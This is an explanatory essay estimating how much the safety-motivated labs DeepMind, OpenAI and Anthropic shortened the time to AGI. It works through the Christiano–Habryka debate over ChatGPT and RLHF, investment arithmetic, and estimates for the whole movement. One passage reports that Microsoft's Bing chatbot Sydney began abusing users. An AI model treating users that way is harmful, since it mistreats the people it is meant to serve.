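# How much did safety-motivated AI labs shorten the time to AGI? The estimates and their reasoning

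## What the estimates measure and which companies they concern

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Three of the companies closest to building it, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, owe their existence partly to people who thought it might be extremely dangerous. Roughly, they reasoned that AGI would be built anyway, so careful people should lead its development. Critics, many of them from the same circles, reply that these people shortened the time to AGI.

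Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace criticised their own community on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. They wrote that the forum's readers and the neighbouring effective altruism movement had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three companies, with "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The economist Tyler Cowen reposted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. He agreed about the influence but regretted it less than they did.

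Estimates of the effect range from about a week to several decades. Most are informal comments on internet forums, a few sentences long, and their writers often called them guesses. The writers disagree about how technology advances, but much of the spread arises because they were answering different questions. The figures in weeks mostly concern one product release, while the figures in decades concern a whole movement and the three companies it helped to start.

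### The three labs

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, he recalled in a DeepMind statement (2019). McDowell (2026) quotes his two-step business plan: "Solve intelligence", then "Use it to solve everything else". Legg ranked AI first among the threats to humanity this century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Hassabis hoped to contain the danger by gathering the best researchers into a single team, similar to the Manhattan Project, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. The first money came through people who worried about AI. At the Singularity Summit, a conference for believers in superhuman machines, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AGI, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, according to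 Millicosm's *Book Review* of the same history. Thiel seems to have been motivated at least partly by a taste for unpopular bets, since by late 2012 he had declined to invest further, saying DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are better examples of investors worried about AI, though Tallinn's fund joined only in later rounds and ended with about one per cent of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after it had turned down an offer from Musk.

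OpenAI began as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Its founding statement, OpenAI (2015), lists Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, Sam Altman and Musk as co-chairs, and seven other founding members. The founders wrote that it is hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". As a remedy, they proposed a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They promised to publish their work, though an early OpenAI mission page added that they expected to eventually keep some technologies private for safety reasons. Donors committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. The donors included Musk, Altman, Thiel and Reid Hoffman, but also Amazon Web Services and the Indian software company Infosys, so fear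 of AGI can explain only some of the money.

Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI employees. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In its launch announcement of 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) described itself as an AI safety and research company that would make large models more steerable, interpretable and robust. The announcement also lists the team's earlier work, which is an odd mixture for anyone trying to assign blame because it includes both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Some of Anthropic's early money came from safety-minded funders. Tallinn led the first round of $124 million,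 and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to work on AI risk, took part along with the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic announced that the second round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist.

All three are "safety-motivated labs" in the sense that founders or key staff gave the dangers of AGI as a reason for building it. The term refers only to this stated motive, not to how the companies behaved afterwards.

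### The timeline shift

A timeline is the expected date of AGI, or the time left until it. The quantity at issue is the timeline shift, which for any person, product or company X is

timeline shift = (expected AGI date without X) − (expected AGI date with X).

A positive shift means that a company brought AGI closer. If AGI would have arrived in 2034 without the company and will arrive in 2031 with it, the shift is three years. The first date comes from the counterfactual baseline, an imagined history that nobody can observe. Until AGI exists, the second date is also a forecast, so any estimate of the shift is the difference between two uncertain dates.

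"Expected" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the mean of the possible dates or to the median, the date that AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after. Suppose there are five equally likely futures, and the table gives the years until AGI in each, with and without a particular lab.

| | Future A | Future B | Future C | Future D | Future E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the lab | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 57 | 10 | 20 |
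| Without the lab | 6 | 9 | 11 | 21 | 78 | 11 | 25 |
| Shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 5 |

In four of the futures, the lab brings AGI forward by one year. In Future E, where AGI is hard and hardly anyone else would have tried to build it, the lab brings it forward by twenty-one years. The median moves by one year and the mean by five. Two people could agree about every entry in this table and still report shifts that differ by a factor of five, if one reports the median and the other reports the mean, usually called the shift "in expectation".

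Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way as the example, though less so. Legg once gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, barring a global catastrophe, so the late side of his forecast was more than twice as long as the early side. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives one reason for the long tail: growth in computing power and in the research workforce slows further into the future, which spreads the late dates over more years. If a forecaster allows some chance that AGI never arrives, the forecast has no finite mean date, but it still has a median date as long as that chance is below 50%.

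### What writers take out of history

The smallest counterfactual removes one researcher's work over a few years. The next smallest removes a single product release, usually that of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022. Others remove Anthropic during the months when it released its first products, or a group within a company, such as the safety-minded researchers who helped build OpenAI's early language models. The largest removes a whole movement, including its forum, its donors and the three labs.

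These removals overlap, since removing the movement may well also remove OpenAI, and removing OpenAI also removes ChatGPT and probably Anthropic. The figures therefore should not be added together. The shifts for the separate companies also need not sum to the shift for all three. If either of two labs would have made a discovery in the same year, removing both may delay it a great deal even though removing just one would not delay it at all.

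An estimate that removes a lab from history also depends on what its founders would have done instead. Sutskever, whom OpenAI described in 2015 as already one of the world's experts in machine learning, would not have left the field just because OpenAI never opened. A writer who assumes the founders would have dispersed among universities will estimate a larger shift than one who assumes they would have worked at Google with a bigger budget, and people commenting on forums seldom say which they assume.

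### Direct effects, indirect effects and replaceability

A lab affects the date of AGI directly through its own research and products, and indirectly through its influence on others, such as rivals who respond, investors who take notice, students who change subject, and engineers who read its published papers. The direct effect is easier to study because there are papers and models to examine, but the indirect effect may well be larger.

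*Book review: The Infinity Machine* relays Mallaby's account of how Musk and Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard the company's plans and then helped to set up a competitor, OpenAI. If so, an attempt to keep AGI within one careful team helped to produce a second team. According to the same account, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If that is right, Anthropic helped to set off the commercial race with something it had not released, and a study of its published work would miss that effect.

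Some indirect effects do not involve the labs. Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution that the people most afraid of AI are "de facto the greatest accelerationists" because talk of doomsday leads national security officials to take over the subject, and they are unlikely to slow down. He offered no figure, and his argument concerns the shift due to the movement, with little bearing on the shift due to its companies.

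All of these effects are smaller to the extent that others would soon have done the same work, a consideration known as replaceability. Suppose a lab publishes a new training method in 2020 that a second team would have published independently in 2022. The lab has brought the method forward by two years, but it has brought AGI forward by as much only if all later progress had to wait for the method and nobody could have made up the lost time. If the method was useless until faster chips arrived in 2021, the lab brought AGI forward by one year at most.

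Much of the argument about real cases depends on this point. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends that work partly by arguing that, as the technique became more important, it became "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would have developed it. Habryka objected in the comments that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own version except Anthropic, whose example was weak evidence because it employed many of the same people. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because a replacement has to be independent of what it replaces. But the absence of a rival in one year is only weak evidence that none would have appeared in the next three. Christiano attributed the disagreement to a more general difference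 in how they saw technology, which he thought was driven by fundamentals and Habryka thought owed more to accident.

### From an event to a date

Nearly every estimate rests, openly or not, on the same chain of causes:

event → investment and talent → research progress → AGI date.

When a company opens or a product succeeds, investors and executives put more money into AI, and more people work on it, than otherwise would have by that time. The extra money and people speed up research, though less than proportionally, because ten teams working on a problem at once do not solve it ten times as fast. Faster research means AGI arrives sooner. A lab's own discoveries speed up research directly, while its influence on everyone else comes mostly through the extra money and people it attracts to the field.

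In an example with invented numbers, an event raises worldwide spending on AI research by 10 per cent for two years. Because returns diminish, progress runs only 5 per cent faster. Two years at that pace yield 2.1 years' worth of ordinary progress, so AGI arrives a tenth of a year early, or about five weeks. Replaceability reduces this shift. If some other event would have released the same money one year later, only the first year counts, and the shift falls to about two and a half weeks. Each step requires a number that nobody knows well, and the errors multiply. Few writers estimate every step. Many go from the event to the date by judgement alone, which may be no less accurate but gives readers no calculation to check.

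How much a given shift matters depends on how much time remains. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin had still found reasons in July to consider longer timelines possible. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred.

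A year is a twentieth of the remaining time if AGI is expected in twenty years, but half of it if AGI is expected in two. How people use that time also matters. In 2018, Christiano thought that speeding up AGI by a week did no great harm, partly because so little work on reducing the risk was being done each week.

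## The ChatGPT release: estimates from one to sixteen weeks

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to defend the work he had done at the company between 2017 and 2020. Habryka replied that ChatGPT had just proved him wrong. He thought the release had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and amounted to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought the figure unreasonable. Their views moved much closer as they argued in the comments. Christiano thought that without the release AGI would come one to four weeks later, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. These were guesses, and Christiano said he had not thought about his very much, but both explained some of their reasoning.

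The estimates concern a counterfactual in which OpenAI still exists and has trained the same models but does not put a free chatbot on the web in November 2022. They do not cover the effect of the movement as a whole, which Habryka considered much larger.

### What RLHF added

A language model trained only on text from the web continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), whose many authors include Christiano, describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model that answers. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate these examples. This first step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to some 33,000 prompts, and a separate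 reward model learned to predict which response they would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted GPT-3 towards higher scores.

Imitation of written examples needs only the first step, so Christiano and Habryka disagree about what the other two added. Raters preferred the finished model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. Supervised training accounts for part of that gain, but InstructGPT also won about 73 per cent of comparisons against a baseline with supervised training alone. RLHF therefore clearly improved the model, but the win rate doesn't show by how much. A model whose answers were always very slightly better would win every comparison, even though so small an improvement would not start an arms race.

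ChatGPT came from the same line of work but used a stronger model. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its creation, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that his team built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of 2022. The team trained ChatGPT specifically for conversation. Schulman thought this helped both the contractors and the model, because people have an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk, whereas "complete this text in a helpful way" is a confusing instruction.

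### Would supervised training have done as well?

Habryka's first comment treated RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano disagreed, pointing out that GPT-3.5 was considerably more capable than GPT-3 and that OpenAI had already released instruction-following models in between. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for ordinary users, that anyone could try it, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become since 2020. He expected that the effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained the chatbot to imitate good dialogues instead of using RLHF.

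Comparing two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family comes close to a test of what RLHF added. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 by RLHF, using PPO against a reward model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. The RLHF model did about as well as the supervised one on most kinds of task and worse on two, classifying sentiment and judging whether two sentences match in meaning. On one dataset, which tested whether models could identify reviewers' opinions of particular laptop features, the supervised model scored about 86 per cent and the RLHF model about 84. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF mainly made the responses more human-like.

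This supports Christiano, with some reservations. Sounding human may be exactly what sells a chatbot, and the datasets do not measure it. The supervised model, text-davinci-002, also relied on human feedback, since OpenAI had trained it partly on outputs that human raters had given the highest possible score. One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* would have called that a type of reinforcement learning too. Without the whole research programme on learning from human ratings, text-davinci-002 would probably have been less capable. The two models may also have differed in ways that OpenAI did not disclose.

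Users who had tried both text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT disagreed about how much better ChatGPT was. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive. He or she noticed on ChatGPT's first day that it was plainly better. Another, who worked with OpenAI's models most days, had seen the big improvement earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and attributed the excitement over ChatGPT to its free and convenient interface.

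In February 2023 Habryka cited what he considered better evidence. Microsoft had added a chatbot, also known as Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and it soon began abusing users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed how the next best technique performed in practice, and the result was "economically unviable". Gwern added that a model's scores on tame datasets are poor evidence of how it will handle hostile users. Someone else in the thread thought that Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, and that supervised training on highly rated examples could have worked much better. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, Google's chatbot of early 2022, did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, it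 would still fail far more catastrophically than ChatGPT.

Sydney is a single case, the argument from it relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained it, and its web search gave users an extra way to provoke it. But it points to a benefit of RLHF that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. As another commenter suggested, RLHF may improve good answers only modestly while preventing many more bad ones, and a large company deciding whether to release a product cares a great deal about the bad ones.

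Schulman's view falls between the two positions. When Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, he thought that several rounds of supervised training, with people editing the model's own outputs, could have come "pretty close", though it would not have been easy. He thought a single round on purely human-written answers would not have been enough. He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised him. He thought it was popular mainly because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps also because it had crossed a threshold by making fewer things up. Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff had tried it before release, and none of them raved about it.

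RLHF probably contributed less to the launch's success than Habryka's estimate of half. It may have contributed more to OpenAI's ability to keep ChatGPT open to the public for months without a scandal on Sydney's scale.

### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano argued that somebody else would have developed RLHF, and for ChatGPT he thought that person was Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3, and "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka objected that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety and might have stayed away from the work if people had warned him forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that warnings would have deterred him, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

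Schulman's account to Manke gives Habryka some support. He traced the method to a paper by OpenAI's safety team, with Christiano as first author, which applied human preferences to Atari games and simulated robots. The team later used language models to summarise text, and at about the time GPT-3 finished training, Schulman decided to "jump on the bandwagon". So Schulman, the replacement Christiano nominated, had taken the idea from Christiano's team. He might have reached it alone, given his background, but his career is not evidence that he would have.

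Better evidence of independent effort comes from outside OpenAI. By 2021 other researchers had produced FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks written as instructions, and had shown that supervised training on them helped models with new tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each collection, raters preferred InstructGPT to the two resulting models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. The collections leaned towards tasks with answers that are easy to mark, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. Others had therefore found the general idea of instruction training, but not yet the version that customers liked best. Closing that gap without RLHF would have meant collecting better examples, which is laborious but straightforward.

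Critics pressed Christiano on an awkward point in his defence. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived without him too. Habryka remembered defenders of the research telling him, before ChatGPT, that it might well not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had never believed that. He wrote that the point of doing it early was to start sooner on harder safety problems, and that doing things sooner is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. This is consistent, but it means that the costs and benefits both depend on how far RLHF brought forward some safety research and some commercial products.

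### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

The conversion into weeks began when Christiano asked how much was invested in AI in total. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and $100–400 billion spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Ten billion dollars is 2 per cent of $500 billion and 5 per cent of $200 billion. On those terms Christiano was "probably happy to agree", which resolved much of the dispute.

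He guessed that a rise of 2–5 per cent in total investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He noted that the effect would depend on how fast investment was already growing, how sharply returns diminish and how much progress depends on skilled people instead of money. His overall estimate for the release was wider, at one to four weeks, because he thought ChatGPT had also sped things up in other ways, perhaps mostly by drawing more people into the field.

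Habryka accepted the method but disagreed with the result. He argued that the new money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI, and that a dollar spent on AGI research brings AGI closer by far more than a dollar spent on applications (he had previously guessed ten times more). He therefore multiplied the effect of the $10 billion by three to five. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between the big companies, and he arrived at an estimate of eight to sixteen weeks "in expectation".

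A simple rule connects all of these numbers:

shift = extra share of research input × duration × elasticity.

Elasticity here means how strongly progress responds to input. At an elasticity of 0.5, 10 per cent more input makes research 5 per cent faster. This rule works for small, temporary increases and ignores the possibility that early progress speeds up later progress.

Christiano never stated an elasticity, but his answers imply an upper limit. A 5 per cent increase for one year adds 2.6 weeks' worth of input. If that brings AGI forward by less than a week, the elasticity must be below about 0.38. The table uses 0.35.

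| Extra share of input | Duration | Elasticity | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 year | 0.35 | 0.4 weeks |
| 5% | 1 year | 0.35 | 0.9 weeks |
| 2% | 2.5 years | 0.35 | 0.9 weeks |
| 5% | 2.5 years | 0.35 | 2.3 weeks |

Both one-year results are under a week, as Christiano said they should be, and his estimate of one to two weeks corresponds to a boost lasting roughly two and a half years. His figures are consistent with each other, provided that progress responds rather weakly to money. A weak response seems reasonable for a sudden inflow, since companies cannot train experienced researchers or build chip factories in a year. If progress had responded in proportion to money, the one-year boost alone would have shortened the time to AGI by one to two and a half weeks.

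Christiano's estimate of his own influence is also arithmetically consistent. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Three tenths of a per cent of four years is a little over four days.

Habryka's multiplier needs more support. The rule divides the added research input by the existing total, so any weighting of dollars must apply to both. Suppose that a dollar spent on applications counts for a tenth of a dollar spent on AGI research, and that half of ChatGPT's $10 billion went to AGI research, compared with a twentieth of existing AI investment. The average new dollar then counts for 0.55 and the average existing dollar for 0.145, a ratio of about 3.8. A multiplier of three to five is therefore defensible under Habryka's broad definition of investment,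 but it would be smaller if more of the existing money already went to AGI research.

But three to five times Christiano's one to two weeks is only three to ten weeks, with a middle value of about six, while the middle of Habryka's range is twelve. The other six weeks probably come from the small chance he gave that ChatGPT had transformed the race. For example, a 10 per cent chance that it had brought AGI forward by about 65 weeks, with six weeks in every other case, would give an average of roughly twelve. Habryka specified neither the probability nor the size of the effect, so about half of his estimate comes from a possibility that he described but did not quantify. His figure would then be an average raised by an unlikely case, and his median would have been lower.

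In early February, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any previous consumer application. Habryka had not expected growth on that scale and raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, moving it further from Christiano's. Applying that increase to his earlier range would give twelve to twenty-four weeks.

### Can one product explain so much?

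Christiano had earlier objected to Habryka's $10 billion figure on more general grounds. Many things affected investment in AI, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the sales of language-model start-ups. If each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, he argued, the total would vastly exceed the actual variation in investment.

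Habryka argued that his figure of $10 billion was plausible. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50 per cent depending on market conditions and which products succeed, and that products account for half of that variation. If total investment is $200–500 billion, all products together account for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20 per cent of that. He thought this share was about right for ChatGPT, by far the most successful AI product yet.

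Christiano then corrected a mistake in the objection, in Habryka's favour. When independent causes combine, their variances add, and a variance is the square of a typical deviation. If AI investment typically deviates by $100 billion from its expected level, a hundred independent causes could each have moved it by $10 billion, because a hundred times 10² equals 100². By the same arithmetic, a $10 billion effect would account for only about 0.6 to 4 per cent of the variance due to products in Habryka's calculation, if his $50–125 billion is a typical deviation. A commenter added that credits can add up to more than the total even without randomness. If neither of two co-founders could have started a company alone, the whole company depended on each of them.

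These corrections answer the objection that the $10 billion figure is impossible, but they give no positive reason to believe it. They also don't address Christiano's other objection, which he called a huge correction. He argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because language models were much better than people realised, and that people were going to find out sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. On this view, ChatGPT moved some investment forward rather than creating $10 billion of it, so an estimate should cover how many dollars moved and by how long.

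The rule accounts for replaceability by shortening the duration of the boost. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have attracted the same money, a 5 per cent boost lasted fifteen weeks, and at an elasticity of 0.35 it brought AGI forward by about two days. According to Schulman's chronology in Patel's interview, GPT-4 had already finished training in August 2022, which makes this replacement more plausible than it might have seemed in January 2023. GPT-4's release did not depend on ChatGPT's success, but it did depend on OpenAI, so the shorter duration does not apply to estimates of the company's overall effect.

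### Investment after ChatGPT

One commenter thought at the time that Habryka's total was inflated. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, with two-thirds going to equipment and one-third to salaries averaging $300,000, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. Another replied that the larger totals are easier to defend if they include makers of AI chips.

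The companies' accounts since then support the sceptic's view of 2023, but they show a sharp rise in spending from 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together reported capital spending of roughly $150 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023. This rose to about $230 billion in 2024 and nearly $400 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 the four planned to spend about $650 billion that year. These figures are only a rough guide to investment in AI, because they omit salaries and start-ups but include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Still, they suggest that the upper end of Habryka's range for 2023 was much too high.

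A smaller estimate of total spending makes ChatGPT's estimated effect larger. If the total for 2023 was $100 billion, $10 billion was a 10 per cent increase. Over two and a half years, the rule then gives about four and a half weeks, slightly above the top of Christiano's range. Habryka could not simply multiply this by three to five, because a narrower total already leaves out much of the spending he thought irrelevant to AGI.

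The later boom suggests that $10 billion may have been far too low. Annual capital spending by the four companies grew by about $250 billion between 2023 and 2025, and if ChatGPT caused even a tenth of that growth, it was responsible for $25 billion in 2025 alone. But the estimate depends on what the companies would have spent without ChatGPT, which their accounts do not show. Their spending did not rise in the first full year after the release, though this does not prove that ChatGPT had no effect, because data centres take time to plan and build, and Amazon was cutting back on warehouses. By 2024, executives were also responding to GPT-4, rival models and growing sales of AI services. Some of those developments were partly due to ChatGPT, and others were under way before its release.

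Christiano's suggestion about timing implies an upper limit. If ChatGPT started the entire boom, and GPT-4 would otherwise have started the same boom fifteen weeks later, then ChatGPT brought AGI forward by at most fifteen weeks. The effect was probably much smaller, because progress also depends on chips, trained researchers and ideas, and the release did not bring forward the whole supply of these. Habryka's upper figure of sixteen weeks would be one week above that limit.

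The upper bound depends on the assumption about GPT-4. Schulman recalled that people at OpenAI "forgot about chat for a little while" after seeing what GPT-4 could do. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 mainly to software developers, most of the public might not have noticed it, just as they hadn't noticed GPT-3.5. OpenAI might still have released a chatbot a few months later, especially if it had hurried ChatGPT's release because of a rumour about Anthropic. But if the boom would otherwise have started a year later, with another company's chatbot, the upper bound rises to a year, and an estimate of eight to sixteen weeks looks moderate.

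## The founding of all three labs: estimates from months to decades

In August 2021 Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. On 26 January 2023, Habryka and Pace of Lightcone told the office's users why they were closing it, in messages they published that March as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka wrote that the movement had had a "quite large" effect on timelines, though he said he felt uncertain about this and gave no number.

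The numbers came from commenters. One thought that the movement had brought AGI forward by about five years in expectation. Another was surprised that the figure was so low, having assumed that people were thinking of ten to forty years. Somebody else gave a 3 per cent chance to a shift of more than a decade. The longest comment argued for less than four years and is the only one that gives detailed reasoning.

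All of these figures remove the whole movement from history.

### How the movement influenced the labs

Habryka had written down most of his reasons in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. He thought talk about the dangers of AGI had mainly made people excited about building it, and that those who learned of the danger tended to speed up rather than slow down. He also observed that people worried about AGI had been responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI". This suggested to him that their counterfactual effect was large, and that people who think about AGI all day are much better at advancing it than the average AI researcher.

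Another explanation, which he considered somewhat less likely, is that the movement attracted people who were already unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas. The size of the timeline shift depends heavily on which explanation is right. If thinking about AGI made these people more productive, they would have achieved less without the movement, even in the same jobs. If the movement merely attracted able people, they would have been just as able without it, and the shift depends on how many of them would have worked on AI anyway.

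One participant listed seven researchers who would have worked on AI without the movement: Ilya Sutskever, Alex Graves, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Demis Hassabis. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, before Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. Another commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* suspected that many of the biggest advances would not have happened without the movement, and that machine-learning engineers "would just be optimizing another person's clicks". Both views can be true, because an engineer who improves Google's advertising is working on AI but not towards AGI. The scientists would have stayed in the field, but somebody also had to pay them to build general systems. The list omits the people who arranged that, such as Altman, Musk and Legg.

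On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", according to the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. A profile of Yudkowsky in the Indian newspaper DT Next adds that Google owes him something too, and that Altman suggested he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky probably did not welcome the praise, since he had estimated humanity's chances of survival at 0 per cent in April 2022, as TIME (2023) reports.

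Altman helped decide to start OpenAI, so he is a good witness to what influenced that decision. He was an outsider to DeepMind, but his account fits the story of Yudkowsky introducing its founders to Thiel. His remark is much weaker evidence of how far the date of AGI moved, because he ranked Yudkowsky above everyone else without saying how much anyone contributed. In a field with thousands of researchers, the top-ranked person might have moved the date by only a few months. Altman may also have been teasing a critic, since Smoking Robot presents the post as a retort to Yudkowsky's attacks on AI companies.

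Yudkowsky thinks the launch of OpenAI "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In an online argument about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, so the net effect of their lives was their share of the damage "plus a rounding error". His statement can't be converted into a number of years, because he was talking about the chance of survival rather than the date of AGI. Others remember him complaining that everyone had been getting along until Musk ruined it. If that was his main objection, he could regard OpenAI as a catastrophe even if it had not moved the date at all, because two rivals racing to build AGI in 2030 may be far more dangerous than one careful team building it in the same year.

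Some people close to the movement's funders worried about the effects of speaking openly about AI well before ChatGPT. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post about the foundation Open Philanthropy, recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom the foundation treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without concluding that it was very risky. This is one person's memory of a confidential event, but it is consistent with Habryka's complaint that warnings about AGI attracted people to it. It also suggests that the movement sometimes held back information that would have sped up AI development.

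The movement supplied the labs with staff as well as ideas. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a co-author wrote that "a huge component" of the offices had been causing people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic and supporting them in other ways. About 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and partygoers, but nobody reported how many went on to work at a lab. A reader who recruited people to the field in France was puzzled, because recruits there wanted to slow the labs down or work on safety. Recruiting people to work on AI risk evidently doesn't have to supply the labs with staff, though it seems to have done so in Berkeley.

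### DeepMind by itself

Nobody in the discussion estimated the effect of DeepMind alone. That effect would be hard to separate from those of the other two labs, because OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to DeepMind, and OpenAI's employees later founded Anthropic. Without DeepMind, the other two might never have existed in a recognisable form. If so, the founding of DeepMind could have shortened the time to AGI by nearly as much as the founding of all three labs, even if DeepMind's own research contributed only a modest part.

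The movement's responsibility for DeepMind is a separate question. Hassabis is on the list of people who would have worked on AI anyway, and LessWrong was only about a year old when he founded the company, so the forum can have had little to do with it. The movement mainly provided an introduction to a rich investor. If Hassabis would have found another investor within a year, the movement brought DeepMind's founding forward by at most a year. If nobody else would have paid for AGI research in 2010, as Altman's remark suggests, the delay could have been much longer, or Hassabis might have started a company with a more conventional aim.

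The dates also matter for the claim that LessWrong's existence has to be weighed against the labs. Posts on the forum fell from about 3,000 in 2011 to 1,300 in 2016, and a participant who helped revive it described it as nearly dead in 2016–17. By then Google already owned DeepMind and OpenAI had been running for a year, so the revival cannot have helped to found either lab, although it may have helped to found Anthropic.

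### Five years, ten or forty

The participant who put the shift at five years was "very angry" about it but gave no reasons for the figure. The one who had expected to see estimates of ten to forty years also gave no reasons, and was describing what other people seemed to believe, so it is unclear whether he or she agreed. The participant who gave the 3 per cent figure explained it briefly. This participant did not think AGI was bound to arrive early, and so accepted that the details of who did what could change the date quite a bit, but still thought it very unlikely that people close to the rationality community had brought AGI forward by more than a decade.

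A rough calculation shows how much of the progress toward AGI the movement must have supplied for each estimate to hold. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, twenty years after DeepMind was founded, and that progress over those years is steady. Suppose also that the movement accounts for a fifth of that progress, which nobody else would have supplied. The rest of the world would then have needed twenty-five years to get equally far, so the movement would have brought AGI forward by five years. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other estimates and to the half-year that the longest comment used as the low end of its range.

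| Timeline shift | Share of progress that nobody else would have supplied |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% |
| 4 years | 17% |
| 5 years | 20% |
| 10 years | 33% |
| 40 years | 67% |

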